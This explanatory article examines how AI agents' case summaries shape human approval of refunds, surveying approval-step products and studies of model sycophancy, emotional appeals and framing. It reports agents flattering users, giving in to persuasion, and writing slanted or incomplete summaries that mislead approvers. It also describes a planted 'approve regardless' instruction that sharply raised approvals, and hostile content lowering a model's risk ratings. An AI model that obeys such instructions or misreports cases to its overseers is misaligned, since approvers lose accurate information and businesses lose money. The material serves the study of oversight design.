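# How AI agents' case summaries affect human approval of refunds and other customer concessions

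## How a refund request reaches an approver who sees only a summary

Companies increasingly have AI agents handle customer disputes. These agents are programs that use a language model to talk with customers and operate the company's systems, such as its order database and payment tools. At many of these companies, the agent can look up an order or explain a policy by itself, but a person, called the approver, has to agree before it grants a concession. A concession is something of value that a business gives a customer in a dispute, such as a refund, store credit, a discount or an exception to policy.

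The full record of a dispute is the complete conversation together with the order, payment, delivery and account data. Reading all of it for every request would take up much of the time the agent saves, so in some designs the agent also writes a case summary, a short text about the dispute for the approver. But the customer has just spent the whole conversation trying to persuade the agent. If the customer succeeded, the summary may persuade the approver too, even though the approver never meets the customer.

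### From complaint to decision

In a hypothetical case, a customer wants a $240 refund for a coffee machine 41 days after delivery. The shop accepts returns within 30 days and makes an exception only if the customer reported the fault within that window or a staff member promised an exception. The customer tells the AI agent that the machine leaked from the first week and that staff promised an extension. They also mention a new baby and threaten to leave a bad review.

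The agent then checks the record and finds no promise from anyone. The customer's email from day 12 is about a missing part, not a leak, and the customer has already received two goodwill refunds that year. Someone may have made a promise over the phone and never logged it, but nothing on file supports the exception, and the remedy under the policy is a warranty repair. An approval or denial is wrong if a careful reader of the full record and the policy would reverse it, so granting this refund would be a wrong approval.

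The agent can then offer only the repair, in which case no approver hears of the dispute, or it can request the refund, in which case the software pauses it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this pause works in programs built with the company's agent toolkit. The program records an interruption instead of carrying out the action, a person or a policy approves or rejects the action, and the same run resumes from where it paused.

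Intercom's customer service agent, Fin, has a built-in approval step. Perrott, in *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures*, suggests using it for refund approvals, policy exceptions and goodwill gestures. Fin can send the customer a holding message, then waits while a staff member fills in a short form. Fin then carries out the action if it is approved, or tells the customer if it is refused. The staff member can also take over the conversation, which stops Fin altogether. Unless that happens, the customer sees no sign of the review. If nobody answers in time, Fin hands the conversation to the staff.

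Payment companies can require the same approval later in the process, when the money moves. Under the default described in Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a refund needs a human reviewer if the request was made with a key (a software credential) that the business has tagged as belonging to an agent. The reviewer approves or denies the request on the web or in a phone app. Approval triggers the refund automatically, and a request that nobody approves within 14 days expires.

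Some companies keep the human closer to the customer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. In the experiment, 302 workers supervised an AI agent's chats alongside their own, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The supervisors could read the customer's own words in the agent's chats and take over a chat, either on their own judgment or when a monitoring program flagged a problem. Those who took over then dealt with the customer directly.

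Wang and colleagues found that supervisors sent fewer messages and did less to seek information or propose solutions when the monitoring program called them in because a customer was frustrated than when the problem was technical. The study concerns service quality rather than refund decisions, but it suggests that keeping the approver away from the customer has some benefit. An approver who never reads a customer's threat to leave a bad review can't give in to it, as long as the summary doesn't convey the same pressure.

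### What the approver's screen can contain

Whoever builds the approval screen decides how much the approver sees, and the examples in product documentation cover nearly the whole range. OpenAI's guide has one of the barest, in which a support agent wants to cancel an order. The request contains only the name of a tool, "cancel_order", and an order number. The sample code prints the tool's name and then approves the request without asking anyone, which is fine for a demonstration but suggests how little a reviewer might see. Google's documentation for its agent toolkit has a similar example, a reimbursement tool that takes only the amount and requires a manager's approval for anything above 1,000.

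On a screen like that, the coffee-machine dispute would appear only as a refund, an order number and the figure 240. The approver would see neither the customer's story nor the evidence against it, and would have to either open the record or trust that the agent had a good reason to ask. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists showing "the proposed action only" among the common mistakes, on the grounds that it turns review into a formality.

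Slightly more detailed approval screens have room for a reason. The sample approval card in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* shows an amount, a one-line description, the requester's name and two buttons. Stripe lets the agent's software attach a free-text reason to its request, and the sample text in the documentation only identifies the case as a support request from a named customer. A less careful developer could let the agent write anything there. "Machine leaked from first week, staff promised extension" would fit, and it might be the only prose the approver reads before deciding on the $240.

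Fin's card is different because the agent doesn't have to write much of it. The company writes the question in advance, as if briefing a colleague, and can have the card show data from its own systems underneath. For the coffee machine, that could mean the delivery date, the price and the number of earlier refunds. The approver then fills in fields such as a yes or no and a reason. If the company sends these requests to Slack, a workplace chat program, the notice also includes recent messages from the conversation and a button that opens it. The messages let the approver check what the customer wrote, but the most recent ones could easily be about the baby and the bad review, while the email from day 12 is somewhere else. Businesses that use Fin without the rest of Intercom's software have to build the reviewer's screen themselves, and Fin sends their system the question, the fields to fill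 in and recent messages.

Some products designed for refunds include a written case summary. The translation company DeepL markets an agent that reads a refund request, checks the subscription and the policy, and can then pause to present a summary for human approval. Moxo, which sells workflow software, describes AI agents that prepare a summary and point out risks for a senior reviewer, who also receives the original transaction, the customer's history, the policy assessment and any earlier refunds. Moxo's arrangement is much safer in principle, because an approver who doubts the summary can check it against these records. Small businesses can also set up their own version, using a prompt from a how-to post on the forum Indie Hackers that has ChatGPT write up each refund request for a human reviewer under fixed headings, including missing facts and risk flags. The heading for missing facts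 would at least provide a place to note the absent promise in the coffee-machine case.

At the full end of the range, the approver also gets the agent's recommendation to approve, refuse or offer something else. The clearest documentation of this comes from outside customer service. ServiceNow's *Approval recommendations using generative AI* describes requests from security analysts who want to postpone fixing a software weakness, or who think the warning was a false alarm. The AI gathers the history and technical details and recommends approval or rejection. Under the instructions in ServiceNow's *Generate approval recommendations with generative AI*, the approver opens the recommendation, reviews it, and then selects approve or reject "based on" it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an AI stage in an approval process goes further by making the decision itself and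 explaining it. A company can add a human stage that makes the final decision.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends showing the approver a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of what the agent did. This is sensible advice for most purposes, but Amazon's guidance also warns companies not to rely on a language model to rate the risk of a request if that model has read the same untrusted content as the request, because hostile content could lead it to give a low rating. The agent's reasoning comes from a model that has read that content too. A customer who can get a model to rate a refund as low-risk can presumably also get it to write a sympathetic summary.

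### How persuasion travels through the summary

March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. Doubts about the conclusion tend to get lost. An AI agent that searched for a promise and found none may write only that the customer "was promised an extension", and the approver then can't tell that the promise was ever in question. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical staff member who sees an AI summary of a student's enquiry with options to approve, edit or refer. By then, the system has already chosen what is relevant and which action is the default.

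Two summaries of the coffee-machine dispute could differ widely. A sympathetic one might read: "Machine delivered 41 days ago has leaked since the first week. Staff promised to extend the 30-day window. Customer has a new baby and is very upset. Requests $240 refund." A plain one might read: "Customer requests $240 refund on day 41; window is 30 days. Says machine leaked from first week and staff promised an extension. No promise on file. Day-12 email concerned a missing part. Two goodwill refunds this year. Warranty repair available."

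Part of the difference is framing, wording or emphasis that changes how someone judges the same facts. The rest is omission, which means the summary leaves out a fact in the full record that bears on the decision. The favorability bias score measures omission. It is the share of facts favorable to one party that a summary includes, minus the share of unfavorable facts it includes, so it runs from −1 to 1. In this case, two facts favor the customer (the reported leak and the reported promise) and four count against the customer (the missed window, the lack of any recorded promise, the subject of the day-12 email and the earlier refunds). The sympathetic summary includes both favorable facts and one of the four unfavorable ones, so it scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The plain summary includes all six, so it scores 0. The baby is counted on neither side because the policy gives it no weight, although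 it may well carry some weight with the approver.

An approver who takes the sympathetic version at its word and grants the refund is showing over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. How often does a persuasive customer benefit from this? Compare two customers with identical facts, one of whom argues persuasively and one plainly. If the approver sees only the summary, then:

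Effect of persuasion on approval = Σ [P(s | persuasive) − P(s | plain)] × P(approve | s)

Here s is a possible summary, and the sum runs over all possible summaries. The term in square brackets is how much the probability of s changes when the customer argues persuasively. The last term is the share of cases the approver grants after reading s.

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent writes sympathetic summaries for 70% of persuasive customers and 30% of plain-spoken ones, and plain summaries for the rest. The approver grants 80% of requests with a sympathetic summary and 50% of those with a plain one. A persuasive customer's chance of approval is then 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 71%, while a plain-spoken customer's is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50, or 59%. The difference is 12 percentage points, even though the approver never spoke with either customer. If each group made 1,000 requests for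 $240 each, the persuasive customers would get 120 more refunds, totaling $28,800.

With only two kinds of summary, the sum reduces to one multiplication. A 40-point difference in how often the agent writes sympathetically, times a 30-point difference in how often the approver grants the request, gives an effect of 12 points. If either difference were zero, there would be no effect. A company can therefore reduce the effect by changing how the agent writes or how approvers respond. If the agent wrote sympathetic summaries for 55% of persuasive customers and 45% of plain ones, the effect would fall to 3 points. If the agent stayed the same but approvers granted 60% of requests after a sympathetic summary instead of 80%, it would fall to 4. Making approvers stricter across the board would not help, because cutting both approval rates by 20 points leaves the effect at 12.

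The 12-point gap also doesn't measure error, because persuasion can either add mistakes or correct them. On the coffee-machine facts, a refund is wrong for both customers, so the approver wrongly approves the plain-spoken customer 59% of the time and the persuasive one 71% of the time. If the record did contain a promise, both would deserve the refund, and the approver would wrongly deny the plain-spoken customer 41% of the time and the persuasive one 29% of the time. Persuasion would then correct some mistakes, but the customer who didn't make a fuss would lose out.

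The calculation rests on several assumptions, and real companies will break some of them:

- The two customers' cases have the same merits. If persuasive customers tend to have better cases, part of the gap is deserved.
- The customer's manner reaches the approver only through the summary. A notice that also quotes recent messages, like Fin's in Slack, opens a second route that the formula leaves out. Sorting summaries into just two kinds can hide something similar, if the sympathetic summaries written for persuasive customers are also the warmest ones.
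- Both kinds of case reach the approver equally often. This is probably the shakiest assumption, because an agent that writes more warmly for persuasive customers may also ask for concessions on their behalf more often. If it sent up 90% of their cases and 60% of the others, the shares of all customers who got a refund would be about 64% and 35%, a gap of 29 points instead of 12.
- Approval rates stay put. An approver who notices that the agent is a soft touch may start to discount its sympathetic summaries.

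No published experiment appears to vary an agent's summaries in a real refund queue and count the approvals. The nearest evidence comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests in email, documents and procurement. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action and 24.2% when they saw the most detailed screen. The study left deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries for future work.

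## When a customer's persuasion changes what the agent asks for

An agent may request refunds more readily for persuasive customers. This can give them an advantage before the agent writes anything for the approver, so even a neutral summary wouldn't undo it.

Experiments on how easily people sway language models seem to conflict. Models often side with whoever is talking to them, yet a story of hardship hardly affects them when they check a loan application against a credit-score cutoff. A refund dispute resembles both situations, since the agent applies a policy while talking to a customer who wants an exception.

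### Returns under a vague policy

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a real returns desk. It used Amazon's return policy, which requires most items to come back in "original or unused condition" but doesn't define the phrase, and 40 return requests that could be decided in more than one way under the policy. GPT-4o-mini, an old OpenAI model, played the customers using 10 personas, each with a personality, a way of speaking, an age, an income range and a purchase history.

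Every persona made every request, which gave 400 scenarios. Four models played the agent in each scenario: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Of the 1,600 conversations, 34% ended in a full refund, 18% in a refusal and 16% in a handover to a human. Most of the others ended in a partial refund, a replacement or the customer giving up.

Borkakoty and colleagues tested whether a customer's personality affected the result. A judge model, GPT-5.4, scored how well each conversation served the customer's goals and the company's interests, and the researchers correlated the gap between the two scores with the persona's traits. Extraverted customers did slightly better (a correlation of 0.077), as did neurotic ones, who are prone to worry and distress (0.109). Agreeable customers did slightly worse (−0.054). Openness and conscientiousness made no detectable difference.

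These effects are too small to support the claim that difficult customers get refunds. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of the variation in one thing that another accounts for. Neuroticism accounts for about 1.2% of the variation in how well customers did, extraversion for 0.6% and agreeableness for 0.3%.

Even these figures are uncertain. All three correlations are statistically significant by the usual test, but the 1,600 conversations contain only ten personas. If the most neurotic personas were also the most direct, the analysis couldn't separate the effects of the two traits. The score for whose interests the agent served is also debatable. When Borkakoty and colleagues had models from Anthropic and Mistral judge a sample of the same conversations, those models agreed with GPT-5.4 less on this score than on any other.

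The agent's instructions made more difference than the customer's traits. With all four models, agents refused least often when told to be very helpful and most often when told to be direct. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.19. This is a modest effect, accounting for just under 4% of the variation in refusals, but it's several times the figure for any customer trait, and the company writes the instructions itself. Fewer refusals didn't always mean more refunds, because some models handed more cases to a human instead. At a company with an approval queue, those cases would go to the approver.

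Chance mattered far more than either. When Borkakoty and colleagues ran the same scenarios three times, two runs of GPT-4.1 reached the same outcome 69.5% of the time. The figure was 46.7% for Qwen3.6, 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b. Some of this variation comes from the simulated customer, whose wording also changed between runs. Still, starting a new chat would have helped a customer refused by GPT-5 more than having a more neurotic personality.

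Nobody instructed the personas to manipulate the agent, though they had personalities and preferences. A customer who sets out to manipulate it might get much further, as Anthropic's staff did when they talked the AI shopkeeper in the company's Project Vend into giving discounts. The agents in DRIP-R also decided the returns themselves, without needing a person's approval.

### Judging a stranger and answering the storyteller

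Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. Early tests mostly checked whether a model would abandon a correct claim when the user stated a wrong one. Disputes seldom work like that because the agent can't look up most of what the customer says.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, widened the term to cover such cases. They define social sycophancy as protecting a user's "face" more than the situation warrants, where face is the self-image a person wants to maintain in a conversation. A model can do this by praising the user's conduct, or by not challenging an assumption it should challenge. Their test, ELEPHANT, compares models' replies with people's on 3,027 requests for personal advice. It also uses 4,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

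The eight models accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% of their replies to the advice requests, compared with 60% for humans. They offered emotional reassurance in 76%, compared with 22% for humans. On the Reddit posts, they cleared 42% of the people whom the forum had found at fault, ranging from 18% to 65% by model. One of those people had left bags of trash hanging on a branch in a park with no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

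For refunds, the tendency to accept a framing is probably the most costly. The coffee-machine customer might write, "Since your colleague already extended my return window, where do I send the machine?" This question about postage assumes that the disputed promise was made. An agent that answers it as asked concedes the point without deciding it. People do this too, as the 60% figure shows.

A model may simply disagree with Reddit users, which weakens the comparison with humans. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* by comparing each model with itself. They gave seven models 200 posts from the same forum in two ways. In one version, the model commented on what "the narrator" had done, as an outsider would. In the other, it replied to the identical text as a message from the user.

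The models were much softer on the user than on the narrator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the least, but its reply to the user still implied no wrongdoing in 27.7% of the cases where it had found the narrator at fault. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were rare, at 4.0% for Llama and none for Claude.

Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because only the outsider version included an explicit request for an evaluation. Asking "what do you think of this person's behavior?" invites criticism in a way that just telling the story doesn't. People posting on this forum usually do ask for a verdict, so the problem is probably small here. It's more serious for a second set of 400 posts, in which people stated unpopular opinions without necessarily asking anything.

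The same doubt doesn't apply to the next step, in which Li and colleagues left the user's post unchanged and added a note about how the user had recently been feeling. Averaged across the models, a note about loneliness raised the share of withheld criticism on the conflict posts by 12.9 percentage points, one about distress raised it by 10.3, and even one about joy raised it by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest increases, at 17 to 25 points. Claude's share changed little with a background note on these posts, but rose considerably more when the user mentioned the feeling in conversation, by 16 points for distress.

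On the opinion posts, models with such a note rarely switched to full agreement. They more often avoided taking any position, especially if the user was sad, lonely, distressed or angry. An agent with the same habit might avoid telling an upset customer "we have no record of that promise" and pass the request to someone else, without ever saying that a refund is owed. The approver would then see a request that the agent had neither endorsed nor challenged. The agent could still mention the missing record in its summary, but it may be less likely to after avoiding the subject with the customer.

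In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran parts of ELEPHANT on newer models (ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Their "moral sycophancy" measure is the most relevant to disputes because it tests whether a model sides with whichever party tells the story. They presented each of 1,000 conflicts twice, once from the side that Reddit had cleared and once from the side at fault, and the model could reply only with a verdict. Clearing both narrators counted as sycophantic.

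DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface that developers use, but in only 43.0% through the consumer app. ChatGPT was 24.2 points more sycophantic in the app than through the programming interface. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which features of the apps caused these differences. A shop's agent usually runs through the programming interface with instructions the shop has written, so neither figure predicts what its customers will get.

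A careful judge who hears only one side at a time might also clear both narrators, without flattering either, if each leaves out the damaging parts. In a refund dispute, the agent can read the other side in the company's own record. None of these Reddit experiments provided an equivalent.

### Emotional stories and fixed rules

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, wrote nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency-room priority. They gave models the facts of each case and the rules that determine the correct answer. In one case, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rule requires at least 680, so the correct decision is to refuse.

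Each case came in three versions:

- The emotional version added a story that had no bearing on the rule, such as the applicant's fear of losing their home.
- The neutral version added a passage of nearly the same length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. Without it, any effect of the emotional story might really be an effect of a longer prompt.
- The changed-evidence version altered a fact that did matter. The applicant's score became 700, so the right decision was now to approve. A model that refuses everybody would look immune to emotion, and this version exposes it.

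Two measures then compare the emotional and neutral versions:

Decision drift = approval rate with the emotional story − approval rate with the neutral passage

Flip rate = share of matched pairs in which the two decisions differ

Decision drift and flip rate are both needed because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the emotional story turns 10 refusals into approvals and 10 approvals into refusals. Decision drift is zero, but the flip rate is 20% because the story, which shouldn't affect the decision, changed the answer for 20 people.

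Across eight models and more than 14,000 decisions, the drift was −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). The flip rate was 2.9% (194 of 6,734 pairs). Slightly more than half of the flips went against the applicant, so they look like ordinary randomness in the models' answers.

Chun and Elkins also express the result as Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two percentages, and get 0.003. If a third of applicants normally get approval, an h of 0.003 adds about a seventh of a percentage point. For people, Chun and Elkins cite values of 0.3 to 0.8 from earlier research, including 48 studies of jurors told to disregard certain evidence. An h of 0.3 would add about 15 points from the same starting point. No human judged these nine cases, so the comparison is only approximate.

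In the main experiment, the prompt labeled the story as inadmissible and told the model to ignore it, which makes the result less surprising. But the result largely held without the label or instruction. When the prompt called the story an "applicant statement" and didn't say how to treat it, the drift was +1.0 point. When the researchers also removed the rules against considering hardship and placed the story among the facts, the drift was +2.4 points, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to +5.8, so a small effect remains quite possible.

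The changed-evidence version gives more reason for caution. Models made the right new decision in 82.2% of these checks overall, and in 97% to 100% of them in four of the loan and emergency cases. In two of the grade appeals, which depended on whether the student had adequate documentation, they were right in only 44.1% and 55.3% of checks. If a model often misses relevant evidence, it isn't very reassuring that an irrelevant story doesn't change its decision. Refund disputes often depend on documentation too, as in the coffee-machine case, where the record of a promise was missing.

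Chun and Elkins also put a one-line instruction to approve regardless ahead of the model's description of its role, and approvals rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was essentially unaffected. The line was placed where a company's own instructions go, so the test doesn't show how often a customer could get the same result through the chat window. It does suggest that a customer who finds a way to plant an instruction poses a greater risk than one who tells a sad story.

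### Why the results differ

The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, so something about the tasks must matter. Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both experiments. It held back more criticism than any other model when it answered the storyteller in Li and colleagues' experiment, but its approvals moved by 0.8 of a point in Chun and Elkins's experiment.

Clear rules may reduce the effect of a customer's persuasion, and there is some evidence for this. Chun and Elkins tried three cases with vaguer criteria. In the one that asked whether a student had made "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points, but the confidence interval runs from −1.5 to +17.9, so this is weak evidence at best. In 80 of their scenarios, Borkakoty and colleagues added text that settled the ambiguities in Amazon's policy, and the agents' adherence to the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point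 scale. They didn't check whether the clearer policy also reduced the differences between personas, so we don't know whether it made the agents less susceptible to persuasion.

Vagueness alone doesn't make models lenient, though. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases that reasonable people could decide either way. The models gave a verdict on each case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. For most models, about 70% to 80% of the verdicts stayed the same. When verdicts changed, they often became harsher, and 15 of the 20 models were harsher on average. Gemini 3 Flash softened the most and Qwen3 hardened the most. The statements contained excuses and new claims as well as emotion, so it's hard to say what the models were reacting to.

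Wu's jurors, like Chun and Elkins's loan officers, decide about a person without having to reply to them. The models in the Reddit experiments became softer when they had to answer the storyteller directly. Whether the model has to reply to the person fits the evidence at least as well as the difference in rules does, and a customer service agent always has to reply to the customer.

Whether the facts are verified probably matters too. Chun and Elkins gave the models established facts and made sure the emotional stories were irrelevant to the decision. A shop's agent gets the delivery date from a database, but it may have only the customer's word that there was a leak. It might easily ignore a customer's mention of a new baby and still give too much weight to a claim that staff promised an extension, because that claim would settle the case if true.

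Chun and Elkins ran into this problem when they added five immigration cases. They left out rules with many waivers, because a moving personal story could legitimately change the answer under those rules. The emotional stories still raised favorable decisions by 0.8 of a point (interval +0.4 to +1.1), a very small but detectable effect. A returns policy with exceptions for faults and staff promises is more like the rules they left out than a credit-score cutoff.

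Live conversation is the hardest explanation to assess. Chun and Elkins used single prompts, and they point out that loan and appeals offices often decide cases from a file this way. But a customer in a chat can argue back after a refusal, rephrase the request or become more upset. In DRIP-R, the agents' statements drifted further from the policy during conversations that ended in refunds than during those that ended in a handover. The pattern was strongest for Qwen3.6 and gpt-oss-120b, while GPT-5 stayed close to the policy throughout. The customers' persistence may have swayed the weaker agents, or the policy may have offered less support for a refund in those cases from the beginning.

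Explicit rules and verified facts probably explain much of the disagreement, but no experiment has varied them one at a time within the same dispute. Nor has anyone measured the effect of persuasion on an agent that has clear rules, a record to check and a live customer who keeps pushing. A well-run returns desk would have all three, so the small effects in DRIP-R and the near-zero effects on loan decisions are only rough guides to what would happen there.

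The age of the models adds to the uncertainty, because none of these experiments included the strongest models available in December 2026.

| Study | Models | How current they are |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral 7B, Mistral Small 24B | All from early 2025 or before |
| Chun and Elkins | GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-32B | All from older generations |
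| Borkakoty and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 and GPT-4.1; the other two are downloadable models well behind the best |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B | All from older generations |
| Wu | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5.4 (three sizes), GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Llama 4, Kimi K2, K2.5 and K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, GLM 5, Qwen3 | A mix of ages; newer models exist from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen) |
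| Klem and Peters | ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Fairly recent, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have newer models |

### After the agent is convinced

Persuasion might also affect how thoroughly an agent checks a story. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) looked for a related effect they call persuasion propagation, where an argument about one subject changes how an agent later works on another. They argued with an agent about a topic such as climate engineering, then gave it an unrelated coding or web research task. Most runs used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and some used Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three models are now out of date.

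After a persuasive conversation, the agent spent 56% longer on web research than after a neutral one and visited 16% more websites. It finished coding tasks in about half the time. But an agent that had no earlier conversation behaved much like the one that had heard the persuasive argument. It spent 83 seconds on web research, compared with 96 after the persuasive conversation and 61 after the neutral one. The differences may therefore arise because the neutral conversation changed the agent's behavior.

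Agents that changed their opinions more easily didn't show reliably larger changes in their work. So a shop couldn't pick a safe agent just by testing how easily its opinions change in an argument.

A side experiment by Jeong and colleagues is more suggestive. They skipped the argument and told the agent, right before the task, that it believed or disbelieved the claim. Agents assigned belief ran 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for agents assigned disbelief and 4.3 for agents assigned neither. If something similar happened in a refund dispute, an agent that had come to believe in the staff promise might search less for a record of it. This is speculation, because the beliefs in the experiment were unrelated to the task and no agent decided on a concession.

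A convinced agent then has to make the case to someone else, and the argument may become less persuasive when the agent retells it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Rambling?* with chains of models. One model argued for an answer, a middle model received the argument and made the case in its own words, and a final model decided whether to adopt the answer. They compared this with having the first model argue directly to the final one. The tests used multiple-choice questions, on which the first model argued for a wrong answer, and statements of opinion that a model could support, oppose or stay neutral on.

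In one chain on the factual questions, Qwen3-32B persuaded the final model, Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, 54.2% of the time directly, but only 19.6% of the time with Llama 3 8B in the middle. Zhao and colleagues think the middle model repeated the conclusion but couldn't rebuild the reasoning that made it convincing.

Adding a middle model sometimes made persuasion on opinions more successful. In one chain, the success rate rose from 63.9% to 65.5%, which is small enough to be chance. A test with up to three middle models produced a clearer increase. Llama 3 8B changed DeepSeek-R1's opinion 10.9% of the time directly, 23.5% with one middle model and 31.7% with two, but only 21.2% with three. Swapping the order of the two middle models lowered the 31.7% to 22.2%. On factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 8.2% of the time with zero, one or two middle models.

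Opinions may have risen simply because the middle models wrote more persuasive arguments than Llama. A customer who makes a clumsy case to a fluent agent could benefit in the same way. Refund disputes also involve both questions of fact, such as whether anyone recorded a promise, and questions closer to opinion, such as whether a loyal customer with a leaking machine deserves an exception. If the pattern carried over, the agent's retelling would help the customer more on the second kind of question.

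There is good reason to doubt that this result carries over to human approvers, because the final target in every chain was a model. All seven models in the study date from 2024 or 2025 and have newer successors. The three not yet named are o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B.

Models also respond to text that people would find strange. In a separate test without a middle model, Zhao and colleagues found that the persuader succeeded 46.3% of the time when its written reasoning was removed, 61.6% when the reasoning was replaced with random text of the same length, and 70.9% when it was replaced with one conclusion repeated over and over. A human approver who received a summary full of random text would more likely report a software fault than grant the refund.

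## How the wording of a summary changes decisions

An agent can include every relevant fact in a case summary and still favor one side through its choice of words. Here are three summaries of the coffee-machine dispute, none of which mentions the new baby.

- Plain: "Customer requests a $240 refund on day 41; the return window is 30 days. Customer says the machine leaked from the first week and that staff promised an extension. No promise on file. Day-12 email concerned a missing part. Two goodwill refunds this year. Warranty repair available."
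- Sympathetic: "The machine leaked from the first week, and staff promised an extension that we failed to record. The customer is only 11 days past our 30-day window and had already contacted us on day 12, about a missing part. We have put things right with goodwill refunds twice this year. We could offer a warranty repair, but the customer is hoping for a $240 refund."
- Suspicious: "Customer has already collected two goodwill refunds this year and now wants another $240, 11 days after the 30-day window closed. Customer claims the machine leaked from the first week, yet emailed on day 12 about a missing part. Customer also alleges that staff promised an extension, but we have no record of one. Warranty repair available."

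Each version includes all six facts, two that favor the customer and four that count against them, so each has a favorability bias score of 0. The score counts facts and doesn't measure tone. Most approvers would probably be more willing to grant the refund after reading the sympathetic version, though nobody has tested these three versions.

The most important difference is how the summaries treat the customer's claims. The agent knows only that the customer says the machine leaked. "The machine leaked" presents this as something the company has established. "An extension that we failed to record" does the same for the promised extension, even though it mentions that there is no record of it. Both are examples of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. "Alleges" has the opposite fault, since it suggests that the customer is lying.

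Other words imply a judgment about the customer or the company. "Only 11 days past" and "11 days after the window closed" give the same number, but the first sounds forgivable. "Collected" suggests that the customer has a habit of taking money, while "put things right" implies that the company was to blame before. The grammatical subject also matters. "We failed to record" puts the company at fault, while "customer alleges" implies that the customer still has to prove the claim.

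The order of the facts also matters. The sympathetic version opens with the leak, while the suspicious one opens with the earlier refunds, so the approver reads the rest as a story about someone who keeps asking for money. Even the plain version has to put something first, in this case the missed deadline. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the psychology of framing, call framing a natural and unavoidable part of communication. Even very small wording choices can affect people's judgments. In experiments that Stanford (2026) describes, people thought a scientific finding was larger and more deserving of funding if it was about an increase rather than a decrease. An agent could describe the same fault by saying that the machine leaks more each week or that it holds less water.

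### How often models change the tone

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models summarize 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 media interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases on average (about 22% for the reviews and 30% for the interviews).

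Some of these changes are probably labeling errors. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with customers' own star ratings for 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it mislabeled 8% of originals and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would seem to change even if every summary were faithful. Three of the models had rates of only 14.5% to 16% on the product reviews. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing review will often have a confusing summary, so the share of pairs that falsely seem to change should be lower than 15%. Three labels are also too coarse to detect when a summary turns mild irritation into fury.

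The experiment had no human-written summaries for comparison, so it's unclear whether a staff member writing up the same dispute would do any better. One of the academics raised this objection, and Alessa and colleagues accepted it.

The changes went in both directions. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks them down for four of the models. On the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models made roughly as many upward changes as downward ones, while Microsoft's Phi-3 made more than twice as many downward changes as upward ones.

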